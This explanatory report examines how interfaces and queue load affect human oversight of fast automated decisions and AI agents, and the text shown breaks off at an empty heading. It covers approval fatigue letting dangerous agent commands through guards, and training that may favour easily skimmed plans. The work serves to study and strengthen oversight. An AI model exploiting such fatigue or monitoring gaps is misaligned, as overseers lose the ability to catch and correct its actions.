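# Interfaces for human oversight of fast automated decisions: conversation, dashboards and approval prompts

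## What the overseer of a fast automated system has to do

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Shops use automated systems to grant refunds, brokers use them to place trades, and insurers use them to pay or deny claims. AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks in many steps, run commands on their users' computers. The EDPS definition doesn't mention speed, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that oversight depends on the reviewer keeping up with the pace and volume of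 decisions and being able to understand them.

Legibility depends partly on the interface, meaning the screen, controls or conversation through which a person sees the decisions and acts on them. Control rooms and back offices have long used displays with fixed fields, such as tables, charts and alarms. Language models have made conversational interfaces practical, so a person can also ask questions and give instructions in ordinary language.

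In this invented example, an online shop sells household goods, and its refund system reads each customer's request, looks up the order and the delivery record, and pays or refuses. It makes 30 decisions a minute (its decision rate), or 1,800 an hour. One decision in a hundred is wrong under the shop's policy, either paying someone who has kept the goods or refusing someone whose parcel never came. Nothing marks the wrong decisions. One employee, the overseer, is responsible for catching them and has the authority to reverse a refund, block a customer or halt the system.

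### Three arrangements for oversight

In the strictest arrangement, the system cannot pay or refuse anything until the overseer agrees. An approval prompt is a request that a person accept or reject one proposed action before it runs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, breaks such a review into steps: the action pauses, the reviewer sees the context, and the software records the decision and continues accordingly. At the shop, a customer asks for £40 back on a kettle. A box appears with the order, the courier's delivery scan and the proposed refund, and the overseer presses approve or reject. The next box appears only after that, so the refund system runs only as fast as the overseer answers.

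Under exception review, the system acts by itself and sends only flagged cases to a person. The shop might flag every refund above £200, every customer with more than three refunds in a month, and every request that contradicts the delivery record. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes such a scenario for adverse-event reports, in which an AI model would process most non-serious cases alone and pass on those with coding discrepancies or doubts about causality. Oversight then depends on the flags. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over the cases it cannot handle, since it may have no mechanism for doing so. The shop's rules would miss a wrong refund that looks ordinary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same difficulty in supervising AI agents, where monitoring needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

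In an audit, the overseer reviews decisions after the system has carried them out. On Friday the overseer samples the week's refund decisions from the log, compares each with the order and the policy, and reports any errors. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes similar work by tutors, who review records of students' exchanges with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. The shop can use the audit to change next week's rules, though it can't stop a payment that has already gone out. It can still pay a customer whom the system wrongly refused, but it may not be able to recover money it paid to a fraudster.

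*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts such arrangements by what would happen if the person did nothing. If no decision could be made without the person, the person is a "gate", the usual meaning of "human in the loop". If the system would produce a decision anyway, and the person can prevent, change or override it, the person is a "switch", or "human on the loop". Approval prompts make the overseer a gate. Exception review makes the overseer a switch while the system runs, and audit does so afterward.

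The test resolves some unclear cases. If the software holds each flagged refund until the overseer answers, the overseer is a gate for those refunds and a switch for the rest of the stream. If it pays after thirty seconds unless the overseer objects, the overseer is a switch, even if the box on the screen looks like an approval prompt. If the shop releases all its payments in one batch at midnight, a review at ten in the evening is live oversight with a delay, because the money has not yet moved. Baum and Laux also recognise anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets limits beforehand, such as no automatic refund above £200, and revises them after seeing what the system does.

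They reserve the word "oversight" for the switch. In their terms, someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgement is only a gate, and a well-prepared switch may protect people better. In the wider everyday sense, an overseer is whoever is responsible for watching, checking and correcting the system. That sense suits a comparison of interfaces better, since one employee may approve some refunds, watch others and audit the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends such a mixture, with approval required above a certain value or where vulnerable people are concerned, and monitoring and aggregate review elsewhere. The EDPS (2026) likewise asks, in a checklist on human intervention, for oversight in proportion to risk. Whatever the mixture, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person whom an agent asks only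 after it has taken an irreversible action has been notified but has no control.

### Conversational, structured and hybrid interfaces

Now suppose that one customer's refunds look wrong: nine in a month, all for parcels that supposedly never arrived, at three different addresses.

A structured interface has fixed fields and controls. The overseer sees a table with one row per customer and columns for the number of refunds, the total paid, the reason given and the date of the latest refund. This customer's row is red because the count has passed a limit. The overseer clicks on it, sees a list of the nine refunds, filters for those with a courier's scan, and finds that the courier recorded a delivery in seven cases. Buttons beside the list let the overseer reverse the selected refunds or block further refunds to the account. All of this depends on a designer having foreseen the need. If the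 overseer wants to know whether two other accounts share this customer's phone number, and the table has no column for phone numbers, they have to use another tool.

With a conversational interface, the overseer asks questions and gives instructions in ordinary language, typed or spoken, and gets answers in the same form. The screen may hold little more than a text box. The overseer asks why this customer has had nine refunds in a month and gets a paragraph with the dates, the stated reasons and the rule that the system applied. Two further questions bring up the seven delivery scans and the shared phone number. The overseer then writes that the system should pay this customer nothing more until further notice, and gets a sentence confirming the block. No designer had to foresee the question about phone numbers, but the overseer had to suspect this customer and think of asking it. The overseer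 also has to decide whether the paragraph is a true account of what the system did.

A hybrid interface adds a conversational interface to a structured display. The overseer sees the red row, clicks on it, and uses a chat panel beside the table to ask about the phone number. When the overseer types an instruction to stop paying the customer, the system can return a filled-in form with separate fields for the account number, the scope of the block and its end date, which the overseer corrects or confirms.

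The choice of interface is separate from the choice of oversight arrangement. An approval prompt can be a box with two buttons or a chat message that the overseer answers in words, and an auditor can review last week's refunds by filtering them or by asking questions.

### Four tasks and three measures

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law, describes oversight as a loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk of what they find, and decides whether to intervene. Any intervention changes the system's behaviour, which the overseer continues to monitor. The framework's template for practitioners adds that the overseer should record the reasons for a decision, for accountability and audit. The overseer of the refund system therefore has to notice problems, judge them,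 correct them where necessary, and account for those decisions later.

Noticing means picking the doubtful refund out of the stream. Gaube and colleagues treat this as signal detection, the problem of telling a meaningful cue from background noise, and they separate having the right information from being able to spot it. All nine refunds may be in the log, for example, but the overseer may still miss them because they are hours old and scattered over nine pages. Judging means weighing the cues once the overseer has noticed them. Nine missing parcels may point to fraud, or to a courier who leaves parcels in a shared hallway. To judge them, the overseer needs the shop's policy, some experience of customers and a clear standard for what counts as wrong.

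To correct a problem, the overseer needs the authority to act and an action that is available in time and fits the problem. Reversing one refund is not enough if a faulty rule is producing hundreds like it, and halting the whole system is excessive for one dishonest customer. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow and roll back staged actions, because people who can approve may otherwise have no real means of intervening. Accounting comes last and is easy to neglect on a busy day, but if a customer disputes a block three months later, someone who was not there has to establish what the system did, what the overseer saw, and why the overseer acted.

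Three measures for comparing interfaces follow from these tasks. Throughput is the number of cases an overseer can judge per hour at a stated accuracy. The definition includes accuracy because an overseer can approve cases quickly without judging them. Auditability is how well someone can later establish what the system or the overseer decided, on what grounds, and who saw or changed the decision. The third measure combines appropriate trust with the ability to correct. An overseer can fail at it through over-reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, or by abandoning their own correct judgement because of the system's wrong advice. Keeping that judgement is called appropriate self-reliance. Appropriate trust is still of little use without a working control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly calls for evaluations of oversight to measure detection,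 the quality and time of intervention, mental load and recovery, and not only whether an approval button is present.

### Automation bias and the loss of practice

A well-known cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an output as valid mainly because an automated system produced it. The EDPS illustrates it with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to class suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Agreement alone does not prove bias, since officers would also follow a tool that was usually right. But the record of decisions may not be enough to tell bias from justified trust, and where people defer by habit, the process is effectively automatic even though a person signs off. The EDPS cites a term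 for this from a 2019 paper by Wagner, "quasi-automation", and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were running autonomously.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several remedies that change the interface, including making the person judge before the recommendation appears, requiring a written reason for agreement as well as for disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. At the shop, the overseer would see the kettle order and the delivery scan before the proposed refund. Each of these remedies takes seconds that the overseer doesn't have at 30 decisions a minute.

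Automation also changes what the overseer is able to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic paper on this problem, discusses chemical plants and similar processes, with examples from the flight deck. It argues that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The remaining tasks are monitoring the system and taking over when something goes wrong, and automation makes people worse at both.

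Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. People recall knowledge easily only if they recall it often, and the knowledge operators need to improvise in unusual situations develops only through practice and feedback. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also keep a mental picture of the current state of the process, which takes time to build. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. The shop's first overseer may have spent years deciding refunds by hand and recognize an honest complaint at a glance. Her successor has only watched the system, and when an alarm goes off in the afternoon, he doesn't know what has happened that day.

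Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator write a log does not ensure attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

Bainbridge's most serious point is that when rules can fully specify a decision, an operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following them, because it decides faster than a person, on more dimensions and with more exact criteria. At best, the operator can judge at a more general level whether the results look acceptable. And if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should prevail when the two differ. Bainbridge called this kind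 of monitoring an "impossible task". She concluded that an operator who must check the details needs a computer that decides by methods, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

Her argument only partly fits the refund system. She had in mind plants that seldom fail, but a system that gets one decision in a hundred wrong gives its overseer regular errors to find, and she allowed that frequent alarms keep operators in practice. The shop's overseer may therefore lose less skill than a plant operator would, provided that the flags bring up real errors and the overseer checks each one properly. Her point about speed still applies fully, as does her warning that a display ideal for normal conditions can hide abnormal ones as they develop. A dashboard that shows only the day's total refunds can look normal while the system overpays one group of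 customers and underpays another.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents. They claim that overseeing such systems erodes the critical judgement, situational awareness and expertise that oversight requires, and that approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as prompts pile up, makes this worse. They add a mechanism that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers train language models partly on human feedback, so if a tired overseer's quick approvals count as evidence of success, training can favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careless approval more likely.

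Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often across a plan with many steps while it is running. This difference is real, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Theirs is a position paper, and much of the recent evidence it cites comes from people writing essays or supervising coding agents, so applying its argument to someone watching a stream of small refunds is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the refund overseer also spends the day assessing decisions that somebody used to make by hand.

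## How many decisions one person can check

If a system makes 1,800 refund decisions an hour, an overseer who checked them all would have two seconds for each, which is too short to compare a request with an order and a delivery scan. Unless approval prompts slow the system down, the overseer can check only some of the decisions. The number depends heavily on the interface, which largely determines the review time (the seconds an overseer needs to judge one case).

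### Utilisation and waiting time

Utilisation is the share of the overseer's time that the arriving cases take up:

utilisation = cases per hour × review time in seconds ÷ 3,600

If each refund took six seconds to judge, checking all 1,800 in an hour would take three people working without a pause. One person answering approval prompts at that speed would limit the system to ten refunds a minute.

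Exception review cuts the number of cases the overseer must check. Suppose the shop adds a detector, a program that scores each refund and flags the suspicious ones. It catches 90% of the wrong decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. An hour's 1,800 decisions include 18 wrong ones and 1,782 good ones, so on average the detector flags 16.2 wrong decisions and 89.1 good ones. The overseer receives about 105 cases an hour, of which about 15% are real errors. Good decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms produces most of the flags. The detector also misses an average of 1.8 errors an hour.

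This example assumes, without measurements, that the overseer needs 6 seconds to check a table row with the order, the amount, the reason and the delivery scan, and 25 seconds to read a 60-word chat message about the case and type a short reply. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average silent reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, so 60 words take about 15 seconds. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, recorded an average typing speed of about 52 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers. At that speed, the overseer could type eight or nine words in the remaining ten seconds, with no time to think. The volunteers were copying sentences, and 72% of them had taken a typing course, so a clerk who has to compose a reply will probably be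 slower, and the exchange may take more than 25 seconds.

At Brysbaert's average speed, an overseer could read about 24 words in six seconds. One who knows the table may need less time, because the delivery scan is always in the same column. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have several reading speeds, except for the difference between reading a text and scanning it for something. An overseer can scan a table, but has to read most of a paragraph to find out which facts are in it.

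With these assumptions, reviewing the 105 cases takes 18% of the overseer's time in the table and 73% in chat. Both are below 100%, so one person can keep up either way. But cases arrive at uneven intervals, and a case that arrives while the overseer is busy has to wait.

The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, in which cases arrive at random, review times vary at random around an average (following an exponential distribution), and one person handles the cases in turn. A new case has to wait for the cases ahead of it and then for its own review. The average number ahead of it equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time that a case spends in the queue and under review. Clearing them therefore takes that average time multiplied by the utilisation, so:

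average time = review time + utilisation × average time

Solving for the average time gives:

average time = review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

A case takes about 7 seconds from arrival to judgement in the table and about 93 seconds in chat, during which the system makes some 46 more decisions. The chat exchange itself takes only about four times as long as looking at a table row, but the total time is almost thirteen times as long.

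Because the divisor shrinks towards zero, small changes matter a great deal when the overseer is already busy. Brysbaert puts most adults between 175 and 300 words a minute. An overseer who reads at 175 needs about 30.4 seconds for the same exchange, which raises utilisation to 89% and the average time to about four and a half minutes. The detector's settings matter just as much:

| Detector | Flags per hour | Real errors among flags | Table: utilisation and average time | Chat: utilisation and average time |
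|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 105 | 15% | 18%, 7 seconds | 73%, 93 seconds |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 7% | 141 | 11% | 23%, 8 seconds | 98%, about 20 minutes |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 30 | 41% | 5%, 6 seconds | 21%, 32 seconds |

The overseer using the table would hardly notice a rise of two percentage points in the false-alarm rate, but the same rise brings the chat overseer close to 100% utilisation. At or above that level, the queue grows without limit.

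The model also assumes that cases arrive more steadily than they often do. Refund requests, for example, come in bursts after a courier strike. A standard approximation for waiting time accounts for this by multiplying the wait by the average of two numbers, one for how irregular the arrivals are and one for how much the review times vary. Both are 1 in the M/M/1 queue. If the gaps between cases varied twice as much relative to their average, the number for arrivals would be 4, and the average time would rise from 93 seconds to over three minutes in chat and from 7 seconds to 9 in the table. Bursts are a familiar problem in process plants, where many people reduce normal alarm rates to meet recommended targets but pay too little attention to floods of alarms, according to an article from ISA, the International Society of Automation.

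An overseer who is busy 73% of the time may also make worse judgements. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied people supervising simulated unmanned aircraft in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They cite several earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. They add that too little work also makes people lose track of what is happening, much as Bainbridge warned, so the overseer with the table, who is busy 18% of the time, may need other work.

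### How long a case can wait

Whether 93 seconds is too long depends on whether the system holds each flagged refund until the overseer answers. If it does, the customer waits a minute and a half and nobody loses anything. If it pays at once, the money may be gone before the overseer answers.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for building controls into AI agents, treats the cases an agent sends to people as a queue with one or more reviewers. Even when the queue is stable, *SARC* calls escalation ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still reverse the action. The organisation must then add reviewers, escalate fewer cases, forbid that class of action, or refuse by default. *SARC* requires a declared default of refusal for cases that nobody can reach in time.

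Suppose the shop can cancel a payment for two minutes after the system makes it. The average time in chat is within that limit, but in the M/M/1 queue about 27% of cases would take longer than two minutes, so the shop would need to look at the share of cases that overrun as well as the average time. With a second overseer taking cases from the same queue, each person would be busy 37% of the time, and the average time in chat would fall from 93 seconds to about 29.

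*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the cost of sending tasks to a human reviewer. Each escalated task has a fixed labour cost, and the queue adds a further cost, from missed service agreements and lost customers for example, that rises at least in proportion to its length. Under these costs, it can make sense to send a doubtful refund to a person at a quiet hour and let the system decide a similar one when the queue is long. The shop would then check refunds less strictly at its busiest times, when a fault would also affect the most customers.

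### Twenty cases in one message

A conversational interface can cover several cases at once. If the system describes 20 flagged cases in a single message that is still 60 words long and takes 25 seconds, the overseer gets about five messages an hour and utilisation falls from 73% to under 4%.

But this leaves three words for each case. About three of the 20 cases are real errors, and the overseer cannot find them because the message gives no evidence about any particular refund. Batching saves time almost entirely because the overseer doesn't examine the individual cases. It also delays review. Cases arrive about 34 seconds apart, so an average case waits more than five minutes for its batch to fill, and the system makes about 160 more decisions in that time.

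Message length changes the result. If the system gives each case the full 60 words, the message has 1,200 words and takes five minutes to read. Utilisation is then about 46%, because batching saves only the typing. With 15 words a case, the message takes about 76 seconds to read, and a ten-second reply brings the total to 4.3 seconds a case, which is faster than the six seconds assumed for a table row. Chat can therefore match a table if the system knows which 15 words the overseer needs and puts them in the same order for every case, although the message is then close to being a table.

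### How many decisions to sample

Errors that the detector misses are seen only if someone checks decisions without a flag, which an audit can do by sampling. If 1% of decisions are wrong and the overseer picks decisions at random, the chance that *n* of them are all correct is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 298 decisions, so the overseer has to check that many to have a 95% chance of including at least one error. As a rule of thumb, the number needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the error rate.

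Checking the sample takes half an hour at six seconds per decision and just over two hours at 25 seconds. The required sample size hardly depends on how many decisions the system made, so 298 is enough for a day's refunds or a month's if the error rate was the same throughout.

A sample of this size can show that errors exist, but it gives a poor estimate of the error rate. It contains about three errors on average, and a count of one or six would not be surprising. The calculation also assumes that the overseer recognises every error they see. If they recognise only 80%, they need to check about 373 decisions to have the same chance of finding an error.

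Sampling works much less well behind a good detector. Of the roughly 1,695 decisions an hour that the detector doesn't flag, 1.8 are wrong, or about one in a thousand. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these errors, the overseer needs to check about 2,800 decisions, which takes nearly five hours of uninterrupted work in the table and almost twenty in chat. An overseer using the table could check about 315 sampled decisions an hour alongside the flagged cases without exceeding 70% utilisation, and would finish in nine hours. The chat overseer is already above 70% before sampling anything.

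### Fan-out

Roboticists faced the same question when they wanted one person to run several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed fan-out, an estimate of how many robots a user can effectively operate at once. In their simple example, a robot travels in the direction the user gives it until it meets a rock or a tree, and then stops. Neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the user needs to get it going again.

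fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

A robot that runs for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help has a fan-out of six, because the other five can run while the user helps one. Fan-out is the number of robots at which the user's utilisation reaches 100%. In the refund system, one flag arrives every 34 seconds, so by the same reasoning one person could watch at most five such shops through the table and only one through chat. At 70% utilisation, the limits would be about four shops through the table and slightly less than one through chat.

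Researchers still use the measure to plan studies. *FleetScape* (2026), which tests a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, estimated from three pilot sessions that a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds and that taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including five to grasp the situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones. The researchers combined this figure with the times for other interactions, such as take-offs and new routes, in a weighted estimate, which they used to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 for the study. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), on teaching robots difficult manipulation tasks, uses similar arithmetic for ten robots sharing an operator and estimates average utilisation at 8.5% to 30.8%, depending on the task. Those figures are extrapolated from one robot, and the paper warns that such averages do not limit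 how many alerts can occur at once or how long the waiting times can be.

Olsen and Goodrich divided interaction time into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan in a form the robot accepts. This division is useful for comparing interfaces, because a table and a conversation save time on different parts.

The more robots there are, the harder it is for the user to find the one that most needs help. The computer can choose instead, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard the cameras with the most movement, and on a windy night shows trees waving in the car park. The refund detector chooses in the same way, and 85% of its flags are false alarms. Olsen and Goodrich thought that understanding the situation is probably the largest limit on fan-out, whatever the robots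 can do. Automatic choice may make understanding harder because the user does not know why the computer picked a particular robot. They recommended displays that keep information in view so that the user need not remember it, which favours a table over a conversation that scrolls away.

Chat may be better for expressing a plan. They complained that many interfaces make users translate what they want into control settings, and "pay this customer nothing until Friday" needs little translation. But they also described an imaginary robot that takes its instructions in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. Writing those instructions could take more effort than the robot's independence saves. An overseer who has to write a careful paragraph to avoid a misunderstanding has a similar problem.

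They also suggested a way to measure interaction effort without knowing what the user is thinking. The experimenter gives the user a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and measures how much of it they can do while running the robot. If people do more arithmetic with one interface than with another and the robot does equally well, the first interface takes less attention. The same method could compare a refund table with a chat window, and it would include the thinking time that the assumed 6 and 25 seconds mostly leave out.

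### Waiting time and unnoticed problems

The original formula describes an ideal case in which a robot never waits. Cummings and Mitchell corrected it by adding waiting time to the divisor:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a vehicle can run alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, the original formula gives eleven vehicles. If it also waits 30 seconds for that help, the corrected formula gives six. A vehicle may wait either because the operator is busy with another, as in the queue of refunds, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help.

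To measure these delays, they had 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft on missions against air defences. Each participant trained for 90 to 120 minutes, then did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. Participants used one of four displays. The first was a text table of the schedule, and the second showed the same information as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings about busy periods and recommended changes. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, which made the operator a switch in Baum and Laux's sense.

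Once operators had turned to an aircraft with a problem, they took 81.5 seconds on average to send a solution. Aircraft waited 35 seconds in the queue on average. When the operator had not noticed the problem, the average delay was 263.7 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waiting times reduced the predicted number of aircraft one operator could handle by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The smallest reduction, 36%, was with the computer that acted by itself.

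Participants using the display with recommendations did badly in the harder sessions. They became absorbed in rearranging the schedule to remove the busy periods that the computer predicted, and lost track of the aircraft. An overseer who starts a long conversation about one customer could lose track of the other refunds in the same way, though this study did not test a conversation. Only three people used each display, and the researchers warn against generalising. The aircraft also needed new plans only a few times in half an hour, while refund flags come nearly every half minute. The long delays in the study came from problems that nobody had noticed. A queueing formula would probably miss such delays for refunds too, because it covers only the cases that have reached the queue.

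The formula also ignores false alarms. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out this omission in the usual model, which has the operator switch between robots according to their performance. It may not matter much for robots that seldom call for help without reason. In the shop, however, 89 of the 105 flags an hour are false, so leaving them out would make the overseer look more than six times as capable as they are.

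### When more escalation catches less

All these models assume that any review that takes place is a good one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption. It considers a guard, a program that decides whether an AI coding agent may run each command by itself or must ask a person. With enough approval fatigue, a guard that asks the person more often can let more dangerous actions through.

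Turan wrote 125 agent actions and labelled each one himself as safe (42), needing approval (52) or to be blocked (31). He deliberately chose hard cases, such as installing a package or running a disguised destructive command. A guard used rules and a language model to give each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and escalated every action above a threshold. The penalty was 50 points for missing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for missing one that needed approval, and 1 for a false alarm. With these penalties and a reviewer who never makes mistakes, the best policy was to escalate almost everything, because the guard could not avoid all misses without flagging nearly every safe action.

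He then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. This reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward. If the guard escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer checks about half of them with only a 20% chance of catching a dangerous one.

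| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, the safest guard does not escalate everything. Turan simulated the reviews and chose the slope and floor of the fatigue curve without measuring them. He writes that the result follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about people. He credits earlier work for the idea of a tiring reviewer and calls for a human study to fit the curve. Trials and usage records of approval prompts can measure how scrutiny declines in practice.

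Even the labels are uncertain. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, who were cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance, and they agreed only moderately about what was risky. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Turan also thinks that even a fresh reviewer makes mistakes, so the real share of dangerous actions let through would be higher than his figures.

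The shop should not adopt Turan's percentages. Two thirds of the actions in Turan's paper were dangerous by his definition, compared with one refund in a hundred, so escalating 64% of refunds would overwhelm the overseer. His reviewer also never recovers from fatigue. The formula counts reviews but ignores the period over which they happen, so a hundred requests in an hour tire the reviewer as much as a hundred in a month. If the shop's overseer had a capacity of 50 and received 105 cases an hour, they would reach the floor after about 51 minutes and stay there for the rest of the shift, which seems unlikely if they take breaks. Turan excludes fields such as banking fraud, where the truth eventually comes out and an organisation can measure whether the person or the program predicts better. Refunds fall in between, because a courier's record settles some of them and others remain a matter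 of opinion.

The argument holds even without his formula. In the first table, the detector that flags 105 cases an hour sends the overseer 16.2 real errors, and the one that flags 30 sends 12.6. If the overseer catches every error among the 30, the first detector is better only if they also catch at least 78% of the errors among the 105. An overseer who has just dismissed six false alarms in a row, and has less time for each case, may well fall below that.

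### What the formulas leave out

An overseer with a growing queue usually hurries, although the M/M/1 formula requires a constant pace. The queue then stays short but errors get through, so a manager who looks only at waiting times will see nothing wrong. *Queue & AI* (2026) models part of this. A person chooses how long to spend checking a draft from an AI system, longer checks catch more errors, and missed errors can return to the same team as complaints or repairs. Suppose the refund overseer checks each table row for three seconds instead of six and, as a result, misses half of the flagged errors. This saves about five minutes an hour, but if half of the missed errors come back as complaints that take five minutes each, they add twenty minutes of work an hour.

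The formulas also treat every case as separate, but software errors often share a cause. Suppose a faulty rule refuses every customer whose parcel went through a certain depot, and 60 such cases reach the overseer in an hour. Judging them one by one takes six minutes in the table and 25 in chat. An overseer who notices the shared depot after the fifth case can suspend the rule, which also protects the customers that the detector missed. In this situation, the number of cases judged per hour is a poor measure of how much the overseer has corrected.

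Interfaces differ in how well they support that discovery. A table sorted by depot would show the pattern immediately. In chat, one 25-second question about what the last 20 refusals have in common might replace a long search. As with the shared phone number, the table helps only if it has the right column, and chat helps only if the reviewer thinks to ask. The formulas use a fixed review time, which covers judging cases that somebody has already picked out, the task where chat is weakest. They leave out the time it takes to discover that the cases belong together.

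## Laboratory comparisons of chat and dashboards

An interface can affect the overseer's judgement as well as their speed. For example, a fluent paragraph might persuade them to accept a decision they would have rejected after reading a table. Researchers have studied this by giving participants a series of cases with an automated system's advice on each. Some participants use a dashboard and others use a conversational interface. The researchers then measure how often participants decide correctly and how often they follow wrong advice.

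In these experiments, the next case appears only after the participant has finished the current one. The results therefore apply more directly to an overseer who investigates a flagged refund or audits last week's log than to one trying to keep up with 30 decisions a minute.

### Early comparisons with scripted chatbots

Before language models made free conversation practical, researchers tested chatbots that followed a script. Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *To Trust or Not To Trust*, recruited 240 people online to look for student housing in the Dutch city of Delft. Each received requirements, such as a budget and a minimum stay, that only one house in the database met. Half entered the requirements in a web form and half gave them to a chatbot. The system then recommended a house, which they could accept or compare with the full list. For half of each group, the system always recommended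 a wrong house.

On a five-point scale, people's trust in the chatbot averaged 3.87 when its recommendations were good and 3.45 when they were wrong. The web form scored about 2.4 in both cases, so people trusted a chatbot that gave bad recommendations more than a form that gave good ones. Chat users also checked less, opening the full list in 51% of tasks, compared with 79% for form users. When the recommendation was wrong, chat users found the right house in 42% of tasks and form users in 53%.

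The trust score averages answers to 26 questions about the whole experience, including how easy the system was to use, so it partly measures whether people liked the system. Gupta and colleagues do not report a test of the gap between 42% and 53%, and with little more than a hundred tasks on each side, it could be due to chance. Chat users opened the full list in 65% of tasks when the recommendation was wrong and in 38% when it was right. Their trust also fell in response to bad advice, while the trust of form users hardly changed.

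Other work from that period was less favourable to chat. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres (2022) compared a chatbot with menus, people who used the chatbot reported a higher mental load and lower satisfaction. Figliè and colleagues suspect that the older technology explains the result. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), a paper on interfaces that combine chat with ordinary controls, reviews earlier comparisons and adds that chat can become less appealing when people make the same kind of decision repeatedly and become proficient with a graphical interface. An overseer who uses the same screen every working day will soon have that practice and proficiency.

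### Measuring reliance

Trust scores do not measure whether people follow advice when they should. In more recent experiments, researchers therefore ask participants for a decision before and after they see the system's advice, and use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues developed.

Suppose the refund overseer judges 100 requests in this way. In 20 of them, the overseer is wrong at first and the system is right. The overseer changes their mind in 12 of these, so their appropriate reliance on the system is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. In another 10, the overseer is right at first and the system is wrong. The overseer keeps their own answer in three of these, so their appropriate self-reliance is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. In the other seven, the overseer gives up a correct judgement for a wrong one, which is over-reliance.

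Someone who always accepts the advice scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who never accepts it scores the reverse. Neither measure counts cases in which the overseer and the system agree from the start, because researchers cannot tell from these whether the advice had any influence. Researchers also report a simpler figure, agreement, which is the share of all final decisions that match the system's advice.

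### Ten loans and five interfaces

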